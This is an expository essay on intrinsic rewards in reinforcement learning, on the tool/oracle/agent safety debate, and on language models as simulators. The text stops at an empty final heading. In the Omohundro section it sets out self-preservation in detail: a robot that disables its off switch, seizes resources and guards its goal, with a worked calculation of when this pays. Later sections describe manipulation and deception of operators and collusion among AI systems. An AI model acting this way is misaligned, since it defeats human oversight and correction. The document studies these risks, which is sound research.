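Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it reveals part of the real objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only for each step it survived would score well. Without the signal, the separate games became a single continuing task in which death was just another event. The agents still learned to avoid death because it sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict well, and so earned them very little reward. The reward contained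 nothing about survival, though an observer might take this behavior for a desire to survive. If death had led somewhere unfamiliar, the same agents would have had a reason to seek it.

### The agent in front of the noisy television

Curiosity based on prediction error has a well-known weakness called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose that one corridor of a maze produces a prediction error of 8 on the first visit, and that the error halves with each visit, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. In another corridor a television shows random static, and the error there stays at 3 because static is unpredictable. From the third visit on, the television gives the agent more reward than the first corridor does, for as long as the agent watches. Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in a 3D maze, and found that an agent can reward itself this way without getting anywhere. *How to Stay Curious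 while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the remote control mattered because it defeated a partial remedy. Some curious agents use an encoding φ that keeps only the features that help identify which action the agent took. This filters out static unrelated to the agent's actions, but not static that the agent causes.

Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward learning progress, meaning the reduction in error and not the error itself. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as

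rₜ = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

where e(θₜ) is the model's error on what has just happened and e(θₜ₊₁) is its error on the same event after one round of training. In the example, the learnable corridor now pays 4, then 2, then 1, and the television pays nothing on average. The drawback is that a single event gives a noisy estimate of progress, especially early on, when the model is poor at everything. Bhaskara and Wang therefore train a second network to estimate how much error would remain after unlimited practice, and they subtract that estimate from the current error. The second network has the easier job, since it learns only how hard an event is to predict and not what will happen. In a small grid world that mixed predictable and random events, their agent's model became more accurate, and did so sooner, than the models of agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting rarely seen places.

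A reward for learning progress eventually runs out. If the model forgets nothing, the rewards from the corridor can never total more than the 8 units of error it started with. In a closed world, the agent eventually learns all it can and then has no reason to prefer one action to another. A reward for prediction error has the opposite problem, because it can hold an agent in one place indefinitely. Neither failure would show up in a short test, so in this respect a long run does change what a designer has to worry about.

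### Keeping options open and keeping variables in range

Another intrinsic reward, called empowerment, favours states in which the agent's actions make a difference. The empowerment of a state s is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the state that follows:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action (or a sequence of several) and S′ is the resulting state. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action helps predict the result, and the maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. A robot on an open floor that can step in four directions can reach four different places, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end with walls on three sides, it can only stay or step back, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In a locked cupboard, where it can't move, its empowerment is zero. Static on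 a television adds nothing if the robot's actions don't affect the picture. If the robot has a remote control, the television can add at most the information in its choice of button.

The calculation is easy in this example but hard for a robot that sees through a camera. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found no existing solution for vision and set out to extend this type of reward to it. Because empowerment rewards an agent for having options, an agent with no other reward gains from using them only when doing so opens up more. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that existing intrinsic rewards fail in characteristic ways, and that some might make up for one another's weaknesses.

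Homeostatic RL goes back to the problem that occupied Ashby, keeping essential variables within limits. It also draws on the psychologist Clark Hull, who held that bodily needs such as hunger create drives, and that reducing a drive is what makes an action rewarding. Let h be the internal state, h* the set point and D the distance between them. The reward is the amount by which an action shortens that distance:

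rₜ = D(hₜ, h*) − D(hₜ₊₁, h*)

If the set point is 37 degrees, warming from 35 to 36 earns +1 and warming from 38 to 39 earns −1. The same radiator is therefore good or bad depending on the agent's temperature. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers commonly connect RL to variables such as fuel level and temperature in this way. Unlike the homeostat, an agent with such a reward can learn to look for a charger before its battery is low, because it maximises future reward.

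Animals seem to value things according to their internal state. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer on rats that ran down an alley for food. Rats trained while hungry ran faster than rats trained while well fed. When Mollenauer fed a group that had trained hungry and then tested them, they slowed down at once, before they could have learned that the food was now less satisfying. If only the reward for food had dropped, an agent would have had to eat several less rewarding meals before it slowed down. Barto suggests that an agent's state should include an internal part, such as its level of hunger, as well as an external one.

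Drives do not explain everything that animals do. Singh and colleagues list findings that led most psychologists to conclude that Hull's account was incomplete. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar places rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to Harlow's 1950 report that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward. A learned association with food does not fully explain why exploration is pleasant, because children explore very soon after birth and animals continue to find exploration rewarding when food never follows. A purely homeostatic agent whose variables were all at their set points would have no reason to do any of this.

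### Agents that choose their own targets

People also work toward ends that are neither bodily needs nor mere novelty. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, describes a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people develop cognitive set points, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward is a by-product of measuring the distance to them. Some RL agents work on a similar plan. The agent selects a goal g, and its reward is higher the closer it gets:

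rₜ = −d(sₜ₊₁, g)

where d is a measure of distance that the agent may itself have to learn. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) mentions two examples. In work by Venkattaramanujam and colleagues from 2019, the goal is an image, and the agent learns a measure of how far it is from the scene in the picture. Colas and colleagues (2020) used language. Their system learned reward functions from verbal descriptions of what an agent had done while exploring on its own, so that a sentence could later serve as a goal.

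These agents come closer to having goals of their own than the merely curious ones do, because two copies that had explored different places could end up pursuing different goals. But engineers still decide what can count as a goal and how the agent selects one. An agent of the first type can choose which picture to try to match, but it cannot decide that matching pictures is not worth doing.

### Whose goal is an intrinsic reward?

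This limit suggests an objection to all of these systems. An engineer wrote the formula for curiosity, empowerment or drive reduction, so one can argue that the agent is pursuing the engineer's goal indirectly. In some cases this is literally true. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a method that adjusts the parameters of an intrinsic reward until an agent trained on it earns as much as possible on the designer's tasks over its whole lifetime. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to set how much weight intrinsic and outside rewards carry at each stage of training. As Barto explains, the agent's learning procedure receives a number and works the same way whether the number came from inside or outside the agent.

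The two kinds of reward still differ. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) adopts Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, on which an intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they mean, while an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. A coin worth one point is worth one point every time, but a room that was interesting yesterday may be dull today, or dull to one agent and interesting to another. This distinction is about what the reward depends on and doesn't establish who chose it.

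Singh and colleagues reply that no animal chose its rewards either. Evolution gave animals hunger and curiosity because both helped their ancestors to reproduce. The distinction between internal and external rewards doesn't separate animals from programs. The usual diagram of RL shows the reward arriving from the environment, but Barto points out that the box marked "agent" corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward. Another part of the animal's nervous system produces the reward signal, even when the signal is a response to food, so an animal's reward also comes from outside the "agent".

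They tested the evolutionary idea by searching for the reward that would make a simple agent most successful. The agent, which they drew as a bird, lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares arranged in three corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could detect it only from the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Success, or fitness, was the number of worms eaten. The reward could combine two ingredients:

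r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is larger for things the agent has not done recently. The table gives the average results over 200 sequences of worms.

| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on novelty (β₂) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
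| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate by far the fewest worms. It planned with a model of its surroundings that could not represent that a worm had moved, so it kept expecting food where it had found it before and got stuck. Random behaviour at least kept the agent moving. The best reward put far more weight on novelty than on food, which made the agent search the corridors systematically.

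In a second experiment, agents behaved in a way that resembled play. A larger grid had boxes in two corners, and neither box held food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was opening (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half, and by the time food appeared they had already learned how to get it. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. For example, sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

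If a blackbird's hunger can be its own even though evolution produced it, then the fact that an engineer wrote a curious program's reward does not by itself show that the reward is not the program's own. The objection could instead rest on the fact that an engineer has purposes and natural selection has none. When Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward, they had already decided that worms were what counted. Nobody decided this for the blackbird, so its hunger could not be someone else's goal. An engineer can also replace a program's reward overnight, whereas changing an animal's is harder, though a drug that suppresses appetite has a similar effect. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes the difference between engineers and evolution seriously enough to argue that a formal account of goals needs a formal account of evolution,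 and ultimately of the physical conditions that make evolution possible.

I find a different objection more persuasive, one that does not depend on who wrote the reward.

The agent that ate one worm ran for as many steps as the agent that ate 409. "Hungry" was a label in its state, and nothing in the program broke down when hunger went unsatisfied. A blackbird that found only one worm in its life would have died early. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a norm belongs to a system when the system's own continuation is at stake. Neither curiosity nor a simulated drive meets that standard. A homeostatic agent that actually lost its power supply when it failed to recharge would come closer to meeting it, though no closer than Walter's tortoises did.

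People who reject that standard can reasonably say that an intrinsically motivated agent has its own goals in a weaker sense. Its history and internal state determine what it pursues at each moment, and nobody tells it which room to explore next. But the rule for choosing what to pursue based on that history still comes from outside, as it does for the blackbird.

The worm experiment also shows that the reward designers give an agent can differ from what they want it to do. The researchers wanted the agent to eat worms, but the reward they found was mostly for novelty. That reward served their purpose on that grid because searching the corridors turned up food. In a maze with a television, the agent with the remote control follows the reward it was given rather than its designers' purpose. An agent can therefore end up doing something that no one wanted without having written any part of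 its own goals.

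## The safety debate over tools, oracles and agents, 2008 to 2019

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented at a conference in March 2008, argued that a capable system with an innocent goal could be dangerous, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on. Over the next decade, people who worried about advanced AI debated whether engineers should build systems with goals at all, or whether systems that only answer questions could bring the same benefits.

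### A chess robot that resists being unplugged

Omohundro starts by defining an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or something else. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players.

The next premise is that such a system will come to act as though it maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that any other pattern of choice wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system that can rewrite its own code has a reason to find and remove such flaws in itself.

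An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which somebody unplugs it has very low utility. If the robot can foresee being unplugged and can prevent it, doing so raises expected utility, provided that nothing in the utility function counts against the means. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) concludes from this that a robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently.

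The robot also has a reason to acquire resources. More computing power would let it search more moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to protect its goal. If its owner made it care about checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its current goal. Omohundro allows exceptions, such as a system that accepts a changed goal to avoid being destroyed.

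He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Nobody has to program a wish to survive, and the robot, unlike a bacterium, need not depend on its own activity to stay intact. Being off matters to it only because it can't play chess while it is off.

### What a risk of shutdown is worth

Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If nobody can ever shut it down, its future is worth

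1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

Now add a 1 per cent chance, after each step, that somebody shuts it down for good. The system multiplies each later reward by 0.99 for the delay and by another 0.99 for the chance that it is still running:

1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

A small but constant risk of shutdown has halved the value of the system's future, and the system would give up as many as 34 steps of reward to remove that risk. Suppose disabling the switch takes n steps, during which the system earns nothing and the risk continues. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.9801ⁿ × 100. For any n up to 34, this is more than the 50.3 the system would get by carrying on as normal.

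A more short-sighted system, by contrast, does better to leave the switch alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth 10 without the risk and about 9.2 with it, but spending even one step on the switch would lower the total to 8.9. As with the investment that cost 5 and paid back 1 per step, the choice depends on how far ahead the system looks.

A system rewarded for a single answer gains nothing from staying on after giving it, but may have a reason to stay on until then. If the answer takes 100 steps and each carries a 1 per cent risk of being switched off, the system finishes only about 37 per cent of the time. If there is no deadline, one extra step used to disable the switch would raise its chance of finishing to 99 per cent. So a system that waits for prompts could have a reason to resist interruption during a long task, though it would have none to resist being switched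 off between tasks.

All of these calculations depend on the system choosing its actions to maximise summed reward, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. A trained policy may be a set of habits that happened to earn reward, with no estimate of future reward and no representation of an off switch. If training never included a shutdown that the policy could have prevented, nothing in training directly taught it to prevent one. A capable enough system might still work out for itself that it should, the possibility Omohundro had in mind.

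### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs into "castes". *Superintelligence 15*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, summarises three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A member of the group offered pocket calculators, industrial robots and self-driving cars as present-day examples of the three. Even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, according to the guide.

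Bostrom defines his fourth caste, the tool, on a different principle, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted in *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group). An oracle could be a tool in this sense, or it could be an agent with goals whose only permitted action is to answer. Some members of the group preferred to define a tool as something that always waits and does nothing by default. Adding a timer would turn a tool into an agent under their definition but not under Bostrom's, because a timer doesn't give the system a goal.

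*Superintelligence 15* describes a hypothetical AI for which the two definitions give different answers. It would continually read scientific papers and write good popular books about them, without trying to become more efficient at this or to bring about any particular result. It would run all day and start its own work, and the guide calls it an autonomous tool. Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect it to protect its power supply, because it does not compare futures with more books to futures with fewer. The guide describes such systems as plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where a designer can supply enough direction in advance.

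Bostrom thought the castes had much the same ultimate abilities, since each could more or less do the work of the others. He also saw little difference between a genie and a sovereign, because a genie told to keep a company profitable could be busy for decades before it waited for another command. He did not think oracles were clearly the safest either, since an oracle that works exactly as intended gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

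### The case for tools, and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He objected that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He found the same assumption in Omohundro's paper, which defines an AI as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

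His own example was Google Maps. It scores many possible routes and displays the best, and the user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. One could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour. This weakens the step in Omohundro's argument from rational choice to survival. The expected utility theorem does not specify what the utility depends on, and if it depends only on the route on the screen, it is the same whether or not the program is running tomorrow.

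Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool shows A to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. He argued that in nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can always choose the tool version. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting some rather than collecting it itself.

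Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had given one answer in an earlier essay, arguing that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Finding a good answer among all possible answers means choosing what to learn and which lines of thought to pursue. But this is not enough by itself, since Google Maps's search for the shortest route is also guided by a goal of a sort, which ends once the route is found. It is still unclear whether the goals inside a far more general search would stay as narrow.

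Yudkowsky's 2012 reply focused on how the tool informs the user. A programmer has to turn "Describe the consequences" into a goal a machine can compute, such as making the user's beliefs match reality as closely as possible. A tool built to do that could score well by issuing self-fulfilling forecasts. If it announced that a bank would fail, the panic might cause the failure. He also doubted that people could check the answers, because a chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. And much existing software already acts without asking anyone, as when a car's stability control brakes a wheel. Yudkowsky did not rule out that a system limited to planning might be the best design, but he denied that it would be easy to make safe or would need different expertise.

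*Tools versus agents* gives an example of the difficulty with summaries. A disastrous plan would appear on the tool's list as a series of ordinary steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and the person choosing would depend entirely on how well the tool explained where those steps led. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for using a person's resources may well involve the AI itself, since it is the most powerful of them. A tool could then recommend that its user let it act, even if it had no wish to act.

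A tool's safety depends heavily on what it searches for. *Superintelligence 16* compares two tools for making paperclips. One looks for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if the user carried it out. The other looks for the message that would lead to the most paperclips once the user had read it. The second search can favor misleading messages, because a persuasive message scores higher than an honest one that the user rejects. The first does not reward deception, because a plan's score stays the same even if it sounds too terrible for anyone to follow. Karnofsky's tool has to be of the first kind, and somebody still has to notice what is wrong with the plan.

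### Why people might not keep their tools as tools

A safe tool protects nobody if people replace it with an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people will make this switch because agents are worth more money and become more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can therefore at most double its speed. As programs improve, the human can also start to make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about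 2007, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The argument about intelligence is that making choices helps a system learn. An image classifier needs fewer photographs if it can select the ones it is least sure about instead of getting them at random. A network that controls how much computation it uses on each part of a problem can save more for the hard parts. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and it became superhuman only after it played against itself and learned from the results. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting helps should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except communicate.

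The proof is sound, but it uses the word "action" broadly. Choosing which photograph to study next and deciding to stop calculating are both actions in the mathematical sense, but neither gives a system an interest in what happens later. The evidence supports the claim that systems with more control over their own learning and computation perform better. It does not show that they will pursue goals in the world over long periods.

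The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says that companies building language models are trying to make them act more like agents because their customers want it. It also claims that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. That is a stronger claim than the one about customer demand, and it would have to hold even for systems whose developers never tried to make them driven.

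### Many bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most detailed alternative to the single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI in terms of the services it provides to people. Drexler expects general ability to come from a growing collection of these services, including services that develop new ones. Such a collection might supply an agent, but he sees no need for the agent to drive progress.

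His main example is language translation. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, so it might know more than any person. Its task would still be to turn one string of text into another and stop. If developers train it to translate well with little computation, Drexler argues, the training will push it to use computation only for translating. Improving a system at a task does not widen the task. Separate systems can build better translators, and those systems can be large and run for a long time while the translator itself stays fixed and testable.

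This led Drexler to a different use of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, more or less, any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant AI might have terrible aims. Drexler points out that it also allows a brilliant AI to have a small aim with an end point. He associates the drives toward survival and resources with goals that have no set limit in scope or time, and he sees nothing in intelligence itself that produces such goals. He also maintains that the rewards used in reinforcement learning shape systems, which need not seek those rewards.

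His picture depends on three conditions. First, the services have to stay within their tasks, even when developers combine them to handle broad, long-term problems. Second, services that check one another must not collude. Drexler thinks engineers can prevent collusion by using many different systems with different information, having some of them act as critics, and having them face each problem without memory of the last. Third, nobody must have much to gain from building the unbounded agent instead. He argues that nobody would, because a full range of services could already do anything such an agent would be useful for. Gwern's argument about speed challenges this, since a collection of services may be slower when people make the strategic decisions. Drexler also lists risks, including that the same services could help bad actors or help somebody build the dangerous kind of agent.

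### Goals that end with the episode

Other proposals keep the AI an agent but have it maximise reward only within the current episode. Such a system would gain nothing from money in a bank account or a copy of itself on another computer unless these increased its reward before the episode ended.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, designed oracles along these lines. In one design, each question is a separate episode, and a device sometimes erases the answer before anyone can read it. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, based on how closely that answer matches what happens later. If the question is next month's oil price, trying to influence traders earns the oracle nothing, because traders never see the answers that are scored, so it does best by predicting the price. In another design, the oracle can only choose from a short list of answers, which leaves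 it little room to manipulate anyone.

The erasure scheme works only for questions whose answers someone can check without using them, so it suits price forecasts better than plans for a new medicine. The oracle must also be unable to interfere with the device or the scoring. If it gave any weight to success in later episodes, it could have an incentive to use an unscored answer to prepare for them.

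Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2019 putting an agent and its human operator together in a sealed room. The operator sets tasks and gives rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent might still learn to charm or deceive the operator into giving a high reward. But it would gain nothing from persuading the operator to do something outside the room, because the episode's rewards would already have ended.

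For this to work, the room must not leak, and the agent must have learned correctly that its reward depends only on what happens inside. An agent that got this wrong might seek influence outside. Cohen and his co-authors proved that their agent would eventually stop seeking outside power, but the proof applies only after long learning and assumes that the agent will favour certain explanations of its rewards. It also concerns an idealised agent that really does maximise reward over an episode. Engineers who train a neural network in episodes know when the rewards stop, but they can't tell from the training scheme how far ahead the finished network plans.

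A system with this sort of limit can still run continuously. A controller could work for years without a break while maximising its reward separately for each day, starting again at midnight. It would have some reason to avoid a shutdown at noon but none at midnight. Conversely, a prompted system could be idle most of the time and then be asked for a plan that runs for a century.

### What the debate predicts for an always-on system

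Running continuously should not by itself make a system try to preserve itself. The short-sighted system in the example runs forever and leaves its off switch alone, and the tireless writer of popular science would do the same. But the longer a system runs, the more chances it has to act on a long-range goal if it has one, and the more harm an undetected mistake about whether it has such a goal can do.

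Starting itself on a timer likewise gives a system no new reason to survive. But if the system also carries out its own plans, it can act on any reason it already has without the human check that Karnofsky's argument relies on.

If this argument is right, whether an AI resists being switched off should hardly depend on who chose its goals. Omohundro's chess robot gets its goal from its designers and still resists. An agent that chose its own goals each morning and dropped them each evening would have less reason to resist. Resistance should depend on how far into the future the goal reaches and whether the system actually chooses actions by comparing the futures they would lead to. An agent that is switched off can't discover anything, so open-ended curiosity could produce self-preservation as readily as a goal of winning at chess.

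Learning while running is harder to classify, because its effect depends on whether the system has long-range goals. Omohundro's argument implies that a system with such goals will try to control what it learns from, at least where the learning could alter those goals, since a change to a goal is a loss by the standard of the old one. For a system without long-range goals, continued learning mainly makes testing less useful, as it did for Lyft's matching system. That matters for Drexler's case for services, which rests partly on testing a fixed product.

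The participants disagreed most about a system's control over its own thinking. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful mind needs goals to direct its thoughts. If so, giving a system this control might also give it the other drives. On Drexler's view, a system could put a great deal of thought into a translation and have no preference about what happens afterward. Neither side had a system general enough to test, though researchers have since looked for self-preservation in language models.

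## Language models as systems that only respond, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It could translate, tell stories, write simple programs and hold a conversation, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. It did nothing until it received a prompt. The people who had argued about tools, oracles and agents now had a fairly general system to examine, and it fit none of those categories well.

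### What training on text rewards

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, illustrate the training with the words "Elephants don't play". The weights start out random, so the network might give its highest probability to "purple". The training text continues with "chess". An algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly, so that "chess" would be a little more likely next time. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens in this way. The usual measure of the error on one token is

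loss = −ln p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ)

which is close to zero if the network gave a high probability to the token that came next, and large if it gave a low one.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote while working at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that the older vocabulary did not suit GPT-3. One of its reasons was that a network gets the lowest training loss by being exactly as uncertain as the text is, whereas a system that picks actions for their results has no reason to become more random when it is unsure. Suppose that a phrase in the training text continues with "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20.

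GPT-3 learned to continue text realistically, mistakes included, so it is neither an agent in the older sense nor an oracle. An agent in that sense has a goal, and training makes it better at reaching that goal. GPT-3 learned from the writing of people with incompatible goals, who mostly pursued them imperfectly, and from text such as timestamps that involves no goal. It will continue a speech for a policy as readily as one against it. An oracle should give true answers, but GPT-3 might answer a question or continue a story in which somebody asked it.

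Later models such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, behave much like genies, but janus sees following instructions as only one of the many patterns in human writing that a model can continue. The closest fit may be the tool. *Simulators* rejects this category because a tool such as Google Maps serves one specific task. GPT-3 does meet Bostrom's definition of a tool, however, since nobody designed it to show goal-directed behaviour. It still shows such behaviour when continuing a text requires it. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler with a bucket of radioactive material, GPT-3 will work out how to bribe the first border guard.

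GPT-3 looked most like an oracle because it waited for prompts and kept nothing between calls. According to *Simulators*, this resulted from how people chose to use it. They had good reason to use it this way, since the models of the time became incoherent over long texts, but nothing in the calculation required a person to take the next turn. The sentence "The answer is a question" supplies several training examples. One has "The answer" as its context and "is" as its completion, and the next has "The answer is" as its context. The network both reads and produces text, so its output can be fed back in indefinitely. An image classifier cannot do this because it takes in images and produces labels. In janus's own experiments, GPT-3 kept a single process going for up to hundreds of pages.

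### The rule and its characters

*Simulators* proposes distinguishing the network, which janus calls the simulator, from the characters and scenes in its text, which janus calls simulacra. The network is like the fixed rule in Conway's Game of Life that switches the cells of a grid on and off, producing patterns such as the glider, which travels across the grid as a simulacrum develops in text. Similarly, a failed exam is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics that governed every movement of the pen. A character can have goals and knowledge that the network as a whole does not consistently have, and one network can produce several characters with opposed goals on the same page.

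Gwern, the essayist who argued that tools would become agents, suggested that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. An agent that cared about predicting text should have the drives Omohundro described, so it should write dull, repetitive text to make prediction easier, try to improve itself, and resist being switched off. *Simulators* gives a reason not to expect any of this from GPT. During training, the next token always comes from the existing text, whatever the network predicted. Its predictions therefore never affect what it has to predict later, and training can't favour them for their consequences.

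This argument is about the network's preferences, not how the characters behave. If software passes a fictional fraudster's instructions to a real bank, the money moves whether or not the network has any preference about where it goes. The argument also assumes that the network has learned to do only what its training rewards. *Simulators* states this assumption but doesn't say how to test it.

If janus is right, leaving such a model running would give a character more time to pursue a goal, but it would not give the network itself one. The character would last only as long as the text supported it. A change of scene could remove it, and the network would continue the text just as well with another character.

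Most people, however, first used these models after further training. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to make highly rated answers more likely. This produces an assistant with a recognisable manner in nearly every conversation. Developers spend heavily to make their model favour this one character, whereas physics does not favour one student over another. If developers succeed, predicting what the assistant will do is nearly the same as predicting what the model will do, and janus's distinction between the two matters much less.

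The distinction between the network and the assistant would still matter in some cases. The assistant can write a convincing villain, so the network can evidently produce behaviour that the assistant would avoid, and an unusual prompt may bring it out. Experiments are needed to show how well one character holds up over thousands of steps with no user to talk to. But the further training raises a problem for the theory as well as for its usefulness, because a model's own outputs have consequences in reinforcement learning.

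### Whether an output changes what comes next

In the same year that *Simulators* appeared, the philosopher Patrick Butlin based a definition of agency on that difference. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) begins with Fred Dretske's older theory that an action is an output a system has learned to produce in response to some feature of its surroundings, by way of an internal state that correlates with that feature. By this definition, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets is acting. So is AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which is a problem for the theory because AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything.

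AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, so after each output it received the correct answer for that input. The label it gave one photograph did not affect which photograph came next. In reinforcement learning, no one supplies the correct answer, and the next state depends on what the agent did, so an action can be worth taking because of the states it leads to.

Q-learning, the method behind a program that reached human-level scores on Atari games, shows how an agent can learn this from rewards alone. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

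R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. Imagine a game in which the agent can either take a coin, which pays 1 and ends the game, or pick up a key, which pays nothing but opens a door worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each update goes the whole way. The first time the agent opens the door, its estimate for opening the door rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, its estimate for picking up the key rises to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on it prefers the key to the coin, although no one has told it that the key was the right answer.

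Butlin calls a learning process like this one sensitive to instrumental value, and he holds that something is an agent if and only if it has learned through such a process to respond differently to different inputs. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must function to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not generally qualify, because it faces the same machines after each pull of a lever. A robot with a fixed program for getting through one maze does not qualify either, because it has learned nothing.

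Butlin's definition of an agent depends on a system's history. A policy that engineers freeze after training is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. If engineers then record everything the policy does and train a second network to copy it by supervised learning, the copy may behave identically, but on Butlin's account it is not an agent. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a human adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Someone who wants to predict what a system will do next could reasonably regard this as the wrong distinction, since the original and the copy would do the same thing.

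GPT-3 after its first training is roughly in the position of the copy. People choose words for their effects, and GPT-3 learned to predict the words they chose. In use, its outputs become inputs, so it would benefit from being able to choose one word for the sake of later ones, but Butlin argues that it never had the training that could produce this ability. Some translation programs look ahead by comparing several whole sentences before they commit to one. In Butlin's view this is not enough to make them agents, because they do not choose a sentence for its effect on what they will have to translate next.

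In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argued that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. For example, when a chess program considers where a move would lead, the expected result can count in favour of the move, given the program's goal.

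### A model trained both ways

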